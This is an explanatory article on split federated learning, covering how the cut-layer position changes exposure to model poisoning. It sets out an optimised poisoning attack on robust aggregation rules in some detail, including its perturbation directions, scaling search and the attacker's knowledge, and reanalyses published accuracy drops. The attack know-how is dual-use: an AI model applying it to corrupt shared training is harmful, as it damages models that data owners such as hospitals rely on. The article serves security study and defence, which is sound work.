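# Split federated learning: how the placement of the cut layer changes exposure to model poisoning

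## How SplitFed divides a model between clients and servers

Split federated learning, or SplitFed, trains one neural network on data that stays with its many owners. Each owner, or client, runs the first layers of the network on its own data, and a server runs the rest. Hospitals could use it to train a diagnostic model without pooling their scans. A network of small medical sensors could use it to train a model even if each sensor lacks the computing power for the whole model. In *SplitFed*, Thapa, Mahawaga Arachchige and colleagues (2022) created the method by combining two older ones, federated averaging and split learning.

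A dishonest participant can exploit any scheme that merges contributions from many machines. In model poisoning, a malicious client submits altered parameters or gradients to make the finished network perform badly. A SplitFed client holds only part of the network, and the cut layer, where the network divides, determines how large that part is. Moving the cut might therefore change how much harm a malicious client can do.

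### Layers, parameters and gradients

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a sequence of layers to produce an output, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. Each layer uses multiplication and addition to turn a list of numbers into a new list, called its activations. The adjustable numbers used in these calculations are the network's parameters. The networks in Thapa and colleagues' experiments have between 60,000 and 138 million parameters.

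Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the value of a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer, called the label. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases, so subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters lowers the loss. That multiple is the learning rate, η. One training step runs a batch of examples forward through the layers to compute the loss, then works backward from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient. An epoch is one pass through all of a client's data. A round is the training between one averaging of the clients' work and the next, and may contain many steps.

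### Federated averaging and split learning

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, leaves the whole network with every client. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones. At the start of a round the server sends the current parameters w to a selection of clients. Client k trains on its own data for one or more epochs and sends back its own version, w(k). The server then takes the weighted average

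w_new = Σ p_k · w(k),

where p_k is client k's share of all the training examples. The common starting point matters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the result was poor. When both had started from the same parameters and trained on different data, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either parent.

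Split learning addresses the problem that a client may be too weak to train a whole network. In *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018), a client runs the first layers and sends the resulting activations and the labels to a server. The server finishes the forward pass, computes the loss, backpropagates to its own first layer and returns the gradient at the boundary. The client then completes the backward pass, and the next client fetches its parameters and takes a turn. This can greatly reduce each client's computation. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) reports 0.15 teraflops per client for a split network with 100 clients, against 29.4 for federated learning. But only one client works at a time, while the others sit idle.

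### One round of SplitFed

SplitFed keeps the network divided between clients and server, and lets the clients work in parallel. It needs two server roles. The main server trains the later layers, and the fed server averages the clients' early layers. The client-side model has parameters w_c, and the server-side model has parameters w_s.

1. The fed server sends the current w_c to every participating client.
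2. Each client takes a batch of its data and runs the forward pass as far as the cut layer. The activations there are the smashed data.
3. The client uploads the smashed data, with the labels of the batch, to the main server.
4. The main server runs the forward pass through its own layers, computes the loss from the labels, and runs the backward pass down to the cut. This gives it the gradient for w_s, with which it updates the server-side model.
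5. The main server returns to each client the gradient of the loss with respect to that client's smashed data.
6. The client carries the backward pass on through its own layers and updates its copy of w_c.
7. After the clients have gone through steps 2 to 6 for all their batches, they send their versions of w_c to the fed server, which averages them with the weights p_k.

The division also restricts what each party sees. The main server receives smashed data but no client-side parameters, the fed server receives client-side parameters but no smashed data, and the clients never see w_s. *SMoFi* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one central server for both server roles, for simplicity.

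In step 3, the client sends the server its labels, which may be sensitive, such as medical diagnoses. Vepakomma and colleagues describe a U-shaped arrangement that avoids this. The client holds the first layers and the last few, the server holds the middle layers, and the client computes the loss. Thapa and colleagues allow for this arrangement in SplitFed, but their main algorithm shares the labels, as does the procedure above.

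### The client share

Let d_c be the number of parameters in the client-side model and d_s the number in the server-side model. The client share is

d_c / (d_c + d_s).

FedAvg is the limiting case in which the share is 1. The share grows as the cut moves deeper, but not in proportion to the number of layers. For example, a small digit-recognition network from McMahan and colleagues' experiments has two convolutional layers (which slide small filters over the image), followed by a fully connected layer of 512 units and an output layer, with 1,663,370 parameters in all. The layer sizes give the following division.

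| Clients hold everything up to | d_c | Client share | Smashed data per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer and its pooling | 832 | 0.05% | 6,272 numbers |
| Second convolutional layer and its pooling | 52,096 | 3.1% | 3,136 numbers |
| Fully connected layer | 1,658,240 | 99.7% | 512 numbers |
| Output layer (FedAvg) | 1,663,370 | 100% | none |

Cutting this network halfway leaves the clients with about 3% of the parameters, and cutting it one layer later leaves them with nearly all of them. Vepakomma and colleagues note that convolutional networks typically have early layers with few parameters. "Shallow", "middle" and "deep" therefore describe the cut's position in the sequence of layers, and the clients' share of the parameters has to be worked out from the architecture. In this example, the smashed data shrink as that share grows, so a client with very few parameters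 can still send the server many values.

Experimenters usually cut the model near its input, because SplitFed is meant to reduce the computing load on weak clients. Thapa and colleagues cut LeNet and AlexNet after the second layer. *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (Tirana, Tsigkari and colleagues, 2025) places its standard cut at layer 4 of 26 in one network and layer 2 of 35 in another.

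### Two ways to run the main server

Several clients send smashed data at once, and step 4 does not specify how the main server combines their effects on w_s. Thapa and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

In averaged-server SplitFed, the main server keeps a separate copy of the server-side model for each client, trains the copies in parallel, and averages them. In shared-server SplitFed, it keeps a single copy and updates it with each client's smashed data in turn, taking the clients in random order. The clients do the same work in both variants.

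The difference is larger than it sounds. Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence Analysis of Split Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, write out both updates. If G(k) is the sum of the server-side gradients from client k's steps in a round, they come to

averaged server: w_s ← w_s − η Σ p_k · G(k)

shared server: w_s ← w_s − η Σ G(k).

The shared-server update omits the weight p_k, so with ten equal clients and the same learning rate, the single copy moves roughly ten times as far in a round. The order of the clients also matters, because each one trains with a server-side model that the previous client has just changed. Tirana and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ten clients who each held mostly one class. Accuracy was consistently higher on the classes of the clients that the server processed last.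 Overall accuracy was 43% for the shared server and 54% for the averaged server. Han and colleagues, who cut the network much deeper, found the opposite ranking on strongly non-IID data. The shared server beat FedAvg, and its lead grew as they went from 10 clients to 100. The two variants are different training algorithms, and which one does better depends on the setting.

Papers on SplitFed use the labels V1 and V2 in different ways. Thapa and colleagues call the averaged-server variant SFLV1 and the shared-server variant SFLV2, and most later authors follow them. But *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2022), the first study of model poisoning in SplitFed, uses V1, V2 and V3 for three positions of the cut, from shallow to deep, all with a shared server. Its V1 results are therefore for a shallow cut in the variant that most authors call SFLV2.

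### Why the cut leaves averaged-server training unchanged

With honest clients, averaged-server SplitFed performs the same computation as FedAvg, wherever the cut lies. The reason is the chain rule of calculus. Let x be an input and y its label. The client computes the smashed data h from x and w_c, and the server computes the loss from h, w_s and y. Three derivatives matter:

g_s = ∂loss/∂w_s, which the server computes from h and y;

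r = ∂loss/∂h, which the server computes and sends back;

g_c = (∂h/∂w_c)ᵀ · r, which the client computes from x and r.

By the chain rule, g_c equals the derivative of the loss with respect to w_c in the undivided network. Concatenating g_c and g_s gives the full gradient that a FedAvg client would have computed alone.

In the simplest case, each side has one parameter. The client computes h = w_c·x, the server predicts w_s·h, and the loss is half the squared error. With x = 2, y = 10, w_c = 1 and w_s = 3, the client sends h = 2 and the server predicts 6, an error of −4. The server's gradient for w_s is −4 × 2 = −8, and it returns r = −4 × 3 = −12 to the client. The client multiplies r by x to get its gradient, g_c = −24. Differentiating the loss of the undivided model gives the same two gradients.

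If client k's two parts start the round equal to FedAvg's w and each takes the same gradient step as in FedAvg, they still match FedAvg's w(k) after one step, and so after any number of steps. Averaging works on each parameter separately, so averaging the client-side models in one place and the server-side copies in another gives the same numbers as averaging whole models. This argument doesn't depend on where the model is cut. Gupta and Raskar had used the same reasoning to show that sequential split learning reproduces ordinary training on a single machine.

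The argument requires both systems to start from the same parameters and use the same clients, batches, random draws, learning rate and optimiser. The optimiser must update each parameter independently, as plain gradient descent does with or without momentum. This rules out optimisers that rescale the gradient by its overall length, because neither side of the cut has the whole gradient. The main server must also average its copies of the server-side model at the same time as the fed server averages the client-side models, and with the same weights. Han and colleagues state that when the two averaging intervals are equal, averaged-server SplitFed "can be regarded as FL".

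How often the main server averages its copies affects accuracy. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Yang and colleagues, averaging after every step gave 68.1% and averaging after every local epoch gave 77.8%, while FedAvg reached 77.2%.

The original SplitFed algorithm only partly meets the conditions for equivalence with FedAvg. In their text, Thapa and colleagues describe separate server-side models that the main server trains in parallel and averages once per global epoch, which meets the conditions. In their pseudocode, however, the client updates w_c in every local epoch, while the server updates w_s only once, at the end of the round, from the averaged gradients. This is equivalent to FedAvg when each client takes a single local step, but not when clients take more, because the client-side model then changes while the server-side model stays fixed. The pseudocode also clips the clients' gradients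 and adds noise for privacy, which FedAvg does not do, though Thapa and colleagues left both out when they compared accuracies.

Their measured accuracies do differ. LeNet on CIFAR-10 reached 69.4% under FedAvg and 62.6% under averaged-server SplitFed; ResNet18 on skin-lesion images reached 77.5% and 79% respectively. Thapa and colleagues suggest that FedAvg often did better because it averages the full model every epoch. But averaged-server SplitFed, as their text describes it, also averages every parameter every epoch, so this cannot explain the difference unless their code departed from that description. Han and colleagues set the two averaging intervals equal and still found that averaged-server accuracy rose as the cut moved deeper. If all the conditions had held, moving the cut would not have changed the accuracy.

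The averaged-server variant is therefore equivalent to federated learning only in its idealised form, and an implementation's accuracy may differ by several points. Tirana and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable and plot them as one method, which this evidence does not justify. The equivalence is still useful for studying poisoning, because an experimenter who meets its conditions can move the cut and change only which parameters the attacker holds. With a shared server-side model, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments, a comparison with FedAvg also compares two training algorithms.

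### What a malicious client can alter

A malicious FedAvg client holds the entire model. It can train on false data or labels, or skip training and submit any d_c + d_s numbers as its w(k).

A malicious SplitFed client has three channels:

- **Client-side parameters.** It can send the fed server any d_c numbers in place of an honestly trained w_c. This is the direct counterpart of model poisoning in FedAvg, and the client share measures its size.
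- **Smashed data.** It can send the main server activations that no honest forward pass would produce.
- **Labels.** It can send false labels with honest smashed data, and otherwise follow the procedure. This is label flipping.

A client cannot see or change w_s directly, but it can influence w_s because the server computes g_s from whatever h and y the client sends. In the one-parameter example, the honest gradient was −8, and a learning rate of 0.01 moves w_s from 3 to 3.08. If the client reports the label as −10, the error becomes 16 and the gradient becomes 32, so w_s falls to 2.68, four times as far as the honest update and in the wrong direction. Sending h = −2 with the true label has the same effect on w_s.

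If the server keeps a separate copy of its layers for each client and averages them, a malicious client first corrupts its own copy, which then enters the average with weight p_k. If all clients share one copy, the attacker corrupts it directly, and honest clients that come later in the same round receive gradients from the corrupted model. In the U-shaped arrangement, the client holds the last layers and sends the server a gradient from them instead of labels. It can falsify this gradient just as easily, and the parameters of those last layers count towards the client share.

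Khan and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on only the client-side parameters. They assume that the attacker can change the weights and gradients on the clients it controls and that both servers are honest. They suggest attacks through smashed data as future work.

### Rules for averaging in the presence of attackers

A single client can shift a plain average by any amount if it submits an extreme enough value. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits this effect. Suppose n clients submit updates, and the rule is designed for at most m malicious clients.

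For each parameter, the trimmed mean sorts the n submitted values, discards the m largest and the m smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2m. The median takes the middle value for each parameter. If five clients submit 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9 for one parameter, the plain average is 1.96, the trimmed mean with m = 1 is 0.23, and the median is 0.2.

Krum compares whole updates. It gives update u_i the score

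score(i) = Σ ‖u_i − u_j‖², summed over the n − m − 2 other updates nearest to u_i,

and adopts the single update with the lowest score. An update far from all the others scores badly, and Krum passes it over.

In SplitFed, the fed server applies a robust aggregation rule to the client-side models, so the rule covers their d_c parameters but does not cover smashed data or labels. The trimmed mean and the median combine each parameter's submitted values separately, so moving the cut does not change how they handle a given parameter. Krum computes distances over all d_c parameters together, so moving the cut can change which client's update it selects. An averaged main server could apply its own rule to its n copies of the server-side model, but a shared main server has only one copy and therefore no others to compare it with.

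## The theoretical argument: why a larger client share gives an attacker more room

Robust aggregation limits what a malicious client can do to each parameter, but a client submits many parameters at once. Khan and colleagues reasoned that an update with more parameters gives an attacker more space to alter the model without standing out. They therefore predicted that attacks on robust aggregation would do less harm in SplitFed, where clients hold only part of the model. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *MISA*, call the robustness of SplitFed a conventional belief and challenge it with an attack that also goes through the smashed data.

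The prediction goes back to *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021) by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who are also Khan's co-authors. ("Byzantine" describes a participant that may send anything at all.) The first lesson they drew from attacking FedAvg was a "curse of dimensionality", meaning that the error bounds of robust rules grow with the number of parameters. They argued that a server therefore needs to reduce the dimension of the updates before it filters them. A shallow cut does this as a side effect, because it leaves fewer parameters on the client.

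### The optimised attack

An update far from the honest ones would do great harm if it entered the average, but a robust rule is likely to discard it. An update close to the honest ones gets through and changes little. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr search for the most harmful compromise. Let b be the average of the honest updates that the attacker knows. Every malicious client submits the same vector

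u_mal = b + γ · p,

where p is a perturbation direction and the number γ sets how far to go along it. If A is the server's aggregation rule and clients 1 to m are malicious, the attacker chooses γ to maximise

‖b − A(u_mal, …, u_mal, u_(m+1), …, u_n)‖,

the distance between the honest average and what the server ends up with. Ideally the attacker would optimise p as well. But robust rules sort and select, which makes them non-differentiable in general, so gradient methods don't readily apply. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore fix p and search over γ alone.

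They try three directions: the opposite of b scaled to length 1, the opposite of the sign of each entry of b, and minus the standard deviation of each parameter across the honest updates. The third makes the largest changes to the parameters that vary most across honest updates. On CIFAR-10, it did the most damage against every rule they compared except Krum. Against a variant of Krum that averages several selected updates, it lowered an AlexNet's accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, compared with 14.2 and 16.3 for the other two directions. On other datasets, another direction did best. Khan and colleagues use the standard deviation throughout.

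The search for γ starts from an initial guess. The attacker raises γ if the attack passes a test and lowers it otherwise, halving the step each time until the changes become negligible. For Krum, the test is whether Krum selects the malicious update. Wan and colleagues point out that this procedure can only reach values between 0.5 and 1.5 times the initial guess, so a poor guess spoils the attack. They add a coarse search before it.

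### What the attacker has to know

To use the formula, an attacker needs the rule A, as well as b and the standard deviations, which depend on other clients' updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr distinguish four attackers, according to whether they know the honest clients' updates, the rule, both or neither. Khan and colleagues assume their attacker knows both. They say that assuming knowledge of the honest updates gives an upper bound on what the attack can achieve, which is fair, since the fed server sends clients only the averaged client-side model.

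An attacker without that knowledge can estimate b and the standard deviations by training honestly on the malicious clients' own data. How much this weakens the attack depends on the data. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's FedAvg tests with an AlexNet on IID CIFAR-10 data, the attack cut accuracy under the trimmed mean by 45.8 points with full knowledge and 45.0 with the estimate. On FEMNIST, where each client holds characters handwritten by one person, it cut accuracy under the median by 30.2 points with full knowledge and 18.2 with the estimate.

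In SplitFed the attack works in the same way, except that b and p have only d_c entries.

### One parameter under the trimmed mean

Suppose ten clients submit a value for one parameter. Eight are honest and send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.0. Two are malicious and send a very low value, such as −50. With m = 2, the trimmed mean discards the two malicious values at the low end and the honest 1.2 and 1.3 at the high end. The remaining six values average 5.5/6 = 0.917.

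The rule discarded both malicious values, but the result still moved by 0.083. The malicious values were trimmed from the low end in place of low honest values, so the rule removed more high honest values than low ones.

An attacker who sends −50 lowers the trimmed mean no further than one who sends 0.7. The honest values have a sample standard deviation of 0.2, so the optimised attack submits 1.0 − 0.2γ. With γ = 0.5 the trimmed mean is 0.967, with γ = 1 it is 0.933, and from γ = 1.5 onward it stays at 0.917. Khan and colleagues describe γ as the highest value that gets past the aggregation rule. That description fits Krum, which accepts or rejects a whole update, but the trimmed mean has no such threshold. Any sufficiently large γ produces the greatest possible downward shift in every parameter whose honest values differ.

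*Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) includes a short proof that the honest clients' values limit the shift. If a malicious value is higher than every honest one, it is among the m highest and the rule deletes it. The same holds at the low end, so every surviving malicious value lies within the honest range. The paper's general formula allows a shift of up to 0.3 in the example, where the actual shift is 0.083.

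The median does slightly better. With two very low values added, the middle two of the ten are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95. The plain average would fall to −9.2 if both malicious clients sent −50. Similar shifts in the trimmed mean and median are possible with many clients. If the honest clients send normally distributed values and a fifth of all clients are malicious, the trimmed mean can move by 0.42 standard deviations and the median by 0.32.

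### From one parameter to millions

Now let the malicious clients do this to all d_c parameters of the client-side model. If every parameter has honest values spread like those in the example, each moves by 0.083, and the aggregated update moves by a distance of

√(d_c · 0.083²) = 0.083 · √d_c.

The limit on each parameter stays the same, but the total distance grows with the square root of their number.

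Khan and colleagues' experiments include VGG11, which they describe as several convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer. They cut the network at its second, third and fourth pooling layers. They don't give the layer widths, but the standard ones are 64, 128, 256, 256, 512, 512, 512 and 512 channels, with pooling after the first, second, fourth, sixth and eighth convolutional layers. A layer of 3×3 filters has 9 weights for each pair of input and output channels, plus one bias per output channel. The first layer has 9 × 3 × 64 + 64 = 1,792 parameters and the second has 73,856. An output layer from 512 units to 10 classes has 5,130.

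| Clients hold everything up to | d_c | Client share | Distance, 0.083·√d_c | Relative to FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer (shallow cut) | 75,648 | 0.8% | 23 | 9% |
| Third pooling layer (middle cut) | 960,896 | 10.4% | 82 | 32% |
| Fourth pooling layer (deep cut) | 4,500,864 | 48.8% | 177 | 70% |
| Output layer (FedAvg) | 9,225,610 | 100% | 253 | 100% |

The distance grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so going from the shallow to the deep cut multiplies the client's parameters by about 60 but the distance by only about 8. With the shallow cut, the client has less than a hundredth of the full model's parameters but nearly a tenth of its distance.

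The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios between the distances are meaningful. The distances are calculated for a single round, assuming that a fifth of the clients are malicious, that the server trims exactly as many values at each end as there are malicious clients, and that the attack reaches its maximum in every parameter. The parameter counts depend on the model's fully connected layers. The original VGG11 ends in three large fully connected layers and has about 133 million parameters, and the same deep cut would leave the clients with only 3% of them.

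### What theory proves about dimension

The calculation above gives what one attack achieves under convenient assumptions. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved limits that hold for any attack. In their setting, each of n clients has s training examples from the same distribution, and a fraction α of the clients is malicious. The malicious clients may know everything, collude and send anything. The server combines the gradients with the median or the trimmed mean. Up to constant factors, the error in the combined gradient is then at most

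median: V · (α/√s + √(d·L/(s·n)) + S/s)

trimmed mean: v · d · (β/√s + 1/√(s·n)) · √L.

Here d is the number of parameters, L is a logarithmic factor and β is the fraction trimmed at each end, which must be at least α. V² bounds the variance of one example's gradient, summed over all parameters, and S and v limit how skewed or heavy-tailed each parameter's gradient may be. For a loss with a single well-curved minimum, the error determines how far training may end from that minimum. For neural networks, the guarantee is only that at some step the true gradient is no larger than a constant times this error.

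The attacker's contribution is the term with α or β. In the median's bound, this term depends on d through V, which grows as √d in Yin and colleagues' linear regression example. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) restates both results, with the attacker's term growing as α√d/√s for the median and as αd/√s for the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean's extra factor of √d probably comes from the proof, which has to cover every set of parameters that training might visit. In the worked example, the trimmed mean moved only in proportion to √d.

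A growing upper bound allows larger errors but doesn't show that they occur, while other work shows that they can. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, note that the coordinate-wise median keeps each coordinate within order α of the truth, but the total error can still reach order α√d in some cases. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, describe the attack on the trimmed mean much as above, with outliers placed at the extreme of the honest values in every dimension. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that without Yin and colleagues' restriction on skewness or tails, the worst case is of order √(αd). If a fifth of the clients are malicious, this multiplies √d by about 0.45 instead of 0.2.

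None of this transfers to SplitFed as a theorem. Yin and colleagues analyse one model under one rule, whereas in SplitFed the fed server's rule covers only w_c while w_s changes alongside it. Their result for the median also requires

α + √(d·L/(n·(1 − α))) + 0.47·S/√s < 1/2.

With α = 0.2, the second term has to stay below 0.3, so n must exceed about 14·d·L. For VGG11 at the shallow cut, that requires more than a million clients, and Khan and colleagues had 100. The trimmed-mean result has no such condition, but its bound is proportional to d, and Choudhary and colleagues call bounds that grow with dimension vacuously large for modern networks. The theory therefore suggests that a deeper cut lowers accuracy under attack, but it doesn't give a usable prediction of how much.

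The growth also depends on the aggregation rule. Yin and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of α/√s + √(d/(s·n)), where the attacker's term, α/√s, does not grow with d. Some rules come close to this bound by finding the direction, across all parameters, in which the updates vary most and removing those that lie far out along it. These rules require a lot of computation when d is large, so in practice the server splits each update into chunks and filters the chunks separately. Choudhary and colleagues built an attack, HiDRA, that shifts every chunk by nearly the maximum, which restores the growth with √d. With a fifth of the vectors corrupted, it cut the accuracy of several models from over 80% to below 10%. A smaller client-side model would need fewer chunks of a given size, so a shallow cut should help these rules too.

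### A deeper cut takes no option away

The following argument is a deduction from the SplitFed procedure, not a published result. It doesn't depend on distances and holds most clearly for plain averaging.

Compare a cut after layer i with a deeper cut after layer j. At the deeper cut, a malicious client can reproduce any attack that it could have carried out at the shallower one, whether through its parameters, its smashed data or its labels:

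1. It prepares the same activations at layer i, true or false, and runs them through layers i+1 to j as the main server would have done.
2. It sends the resulting smashed data and the same labels to the main server.
3. It takes the returned gradient backward through layers j to i+1 and updates them as the main server would have done. This also gives it the gradient that it would have received at the shallower cut.
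4. At the end of the round, it submits the same parameters for layers 1 to i as in the original attack, together with the properly trained layers i+1 to j.

If the main server keeps one copy of its layers per client and the conditions for equivalence with FedAvg hold, plain averaging then produces the same network as the original attack. The worst attack at the deeper cut is therefore at least as harmful as the worst attack at the shallower cut. FedAvg is the extreme case, where a client can run the whole network itself and so can even reproduce the effect of falsified smashed data.

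This argument applies to the best available attack. A fixed method, such as the standard-deviation attack, could still do less harm at a deeper cut. The size of any increase in harm can't be determined from the argument.

With a shared server, the imitation is no longer exact. At the shallower cut, false smashed data or labels directly corrupt the single copy of layers i+1 to j. At the deeper cut, the malicious client's copy of those layers is averaged with many others. Moving the cut deeper could thus remove one way to attack the model while adding another, so the nesting argument doesn't guarantee the trend that Khan and colleagues looked for in their shared-server experiments.

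Robust aggregation also complicates the argument. The trimmed mean and the median treat each parameter separately, so the argument still holds if both servers apply the same rule at the same time. Wan and colleagues set up SplitFed this way, with the main server aggregating one server-side gradient per client. If only the fed server uses a robust rule, a deeper cut extends its protection to layers i+1 to j, which may leave the attacker worse off.

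### How far distance measures damage

Honest updates are also longer at the cut where the attack's distance is 253 than at the one where it is 23. In the example, the honest average is 1.0 for each parameter, so it has length √d_c, and the attack moves it by 8.3% of that length at every cut. The shift is also always 0.45 times the typical distance between an honest update and the honest average, because the number of parameters cancels out of both ratios.

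Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, build such a comparison into their definition of robustness. The squared error of a rule must be at most κ times the honest updates' average squared distance from their mean. For the trimmed mean, *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) gives

κ = 6m/(n − 2m) · (1 + m/(n − 2m)),

which is 2.67 for two malicious clients out of ten, whatever the dimension. The example's actual ratio is 0.20. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, observe that a definition of this kind obscures how the error depends on dimension, because the honest spread on the right-hand side can itself grow with d.

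The definition of robustness can determine whether an aggregation rule appears to get worse as the dimension grows. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) gives it a robustness guarantee that doesn't depend on dimension, while Diakonikolas and Kane state that its error can grow as √d, where d is the dimension. These results are compatible because Diakonikolas and Kane hold the spread of each coordinate fixed and measure the error in absolute terms, whereas the other guarantee is relative to the honest updates' overall spread.

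A larger network under FedAvg is therefore not necessarily easier to poison than a smaller one. The case for a shallow cut is stronger when the whole network stays the same and only the cut moves. An attacker at the shallow cut can displace the layers it holds as strongly, relative to the honest updates, as a FedAvg attacker could, but it cannot directly displace the others. Measured against the update to the entire network, the shift is 0.083 times the square root of the client share, which gives the percentages in the last column of the table. The server-side layers also continue to train on the corrupted client-side model's output and may partly adapt to it.

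Those percentages assume that honest clients disagree equally about every parameter, but in real networks the disagreement varies by layer. If honest clients disagreed ten times as much about each parameter in VGG11's first two layers as about each of the rest, the distance at the shallow cut would be 67% of the FedAvg distance instead of 9%. The calculations above don't show how the disagreement is actually distributed.

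The same displacement can also do more harm in one layer than in another. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, the prediction is w_s·w_c·x = 3 × 1 × 2 = 6. Lowering the client's parameter by 0.1 changes the prediction to 5.4, while lowering the server's by 0.1 changes it to 5.8. Convolution adds to the imbalance because filters in early layers are applied at more positions. On a 32×32 image, VGG11 applies each filter in its first layer at 1,024 positions, but each filter in its last convolutional layer at only 4. The early layers, which a SplitFed client always holds, may therefore matter more than their few parameters suggest.

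### Rules that compare whole updates

Krum doesn't limit each parameter separately, and extra parameters give an attacker a more tangible advantage against it. If honest values vary independently with the example's standard deviation of 0.187 (calculated by dividing by eight rather than seven), two honest updates lie about 0.187·√(2·d_c) apart. If a malicious client submits the honest average displaced by a distance t, its update stays closer to the honest ones than they are to each other as long as t is below 0.187·√d_c.

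For VGG11, that allows a displacement of about 51 at the shallow cut, 183 at the middle cut, 397 at the deep cut and 568 under FedAvg. The attacker can apply all of it to a single parameter for which honest clients send values between 0.7 and 1.3. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe an earlier demonstration of this weakness, which led to a rule that first selects updates much as Krum does and then applies the trimmed mean. Under FedAvg the attacker could also put the whole 568 into the first two layers, eleven times as much as the shallow cut allows there. The parameters it leaves at the honest average make the change harder to detect.

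But a deeper cut also gives a filter more layers to check, and so more evidence. If a malicious client falsifies its activations and then trains the next few layers on them, as in the nesting argument, those layers may look unusual and expose the client. With a shallow cut, the fed server never receives those layers. Xie and Lyu argue in *HealSplit* that defences adapted from federated learning are less effective in SplitFed because they have limited access to complete model updates.

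## Experiments that move the cut and compare with federated averaging

Khan and colleagues were the first to test this prediction directly. They attacked three networks at three cuts each, and then under federated averaging. As they had expected, the attack did more damage at deeper cuts, but the damage didn't grow in proportion to the clients' share of the parameters. In VGG11, malicious clients holding about a tenth of the parameters did almost as much damage as those holding all of them.

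### Three networks at three cuts

Each round involved 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and both servers were honest. The malicious clients used Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's optimised attack and knew all the honest updates and the aggregation rule. The fed server combined the client-side models with the trimmed mean or the median, and the main server trained a single shared copy of the remaining layers. In the FedAvg runs, the server applied the same two rules to whole models, so the baseline also used robust aggregation rather than plain averaging. Khan and colleagues list undefended runs among their contributions, but their tables contain none.

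Two of the networks, AlexNet and VGG11, were trained on CIFAR-10 with IID data. AlexNet trained for 1,000 epochs, with cuts after its first, second and third pooling layers. VGG11 trained for 200 epochs, with cuts after its second, third and fourth pooling layers.

The third network was trained on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in 62 classes. It has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with cuts after the first, second and third layers. Each round used 100 clients drawn at random from about 3,550. When the malicious clients poisoned every round at the learning rate used for CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed below 10%. Khan and colleagues therefore reported FEMNIST results for a milder attack, in which they lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 and let training run for several rounds before the poisoning began.

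### The accuracy drops

The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points.

| Network and rule | Shallow cut | Middle cut | Deep cut | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, trimmed mean | 14.68 | 40.93 | 46 | 47 |
| VGG11, median | 6.81 | 36.92 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| AlexNet, trimmed mean | 9.05 | 29.39 | 41.42 | 49.3 |
| AlexNet, median | 7.42 | 26.34 | 29.1 | 29.19 |
| FEMNIST network, trimmed mean | 0 | 2.3 | 8 | 18 |
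| FEMNIST network, median | 0 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 8 |

In every row, the accuracy drop grows with each deeper cut and never exceeds the drop under FedAvg. AlexNet gives the clearest evidence because its accuracy without an attack is similar at every cut and under FedAvg, between 61.7% and 63.4%. Under the trimmed mean, AlexNet's drop is more than four times as large at the deep cut as at the shallow cut.

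On CIFAR-10, most of the increase comes from moving the cut from shallow to middle, which adds 26 to 30 points for VGG11 and 19 to 20 for AlexNet. Going from the deep cut to FedAvg adds 0 to 8 points. For the FEMNIST network under the trimmed mean, however, this last step brings the largest increase, from 8 to 18 points.

Wherever there was damage, the median limited it better than the trimmed mean did. Khan and colleagues suggest that an outlier can survive the trimming and distort the mean, but the trimming removes every malicious value outside the honest range. A more likely reason is that the attack can shift the trimmed mean further than the median.

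### Where "five times lower" comes from

In the abstract, Khan and colleagues summarize these results as a five times lower accuracy reduction for SplitFed than for federated learning, but they don't show how they calculated this figure. AlexNet at the shallow cut under the trimmed mean comes close, with a ratio of 5.4 (49.3/9.05). VGG11 at the shallow cut also comes close under the median, at 5.8, but its ratio under the trimmed mean is only 3.2.

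Averaging the six rows of the table reproduces the number almost exactly, but only for the shallow cut. The mean drop is 31.8 points under FedAvg and 6.3 at the shallow cut, a ratio of 5.0. The mean drop is 22.9 points at the middle cut, a ratio of 1.4, and 28.2 at the deep cut, a ratio of 1.1. For VGG11 under the trimmed mean, the ratio is 1.1 at the middle cut and 1.0 at the deep cut.

"Five times lower" therefore fairly summarizes what a shallow cut achieved, but it is misleading about SplitFed in general, because a system with a deep cut gets almost none of this benefit. Papers that cite the result have tended to omit this qualification. Wan and colleagues repeat the claim as a fivefold improvement in robustness over federated learning. Dachille, Huang and Liu (2024), in *The Impact of Cut Layer Selection in Split Federated Learning*, cite the experiments as evidence that SplitFed's smaller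 updates make it inherently robust.

### Damage compared with client share

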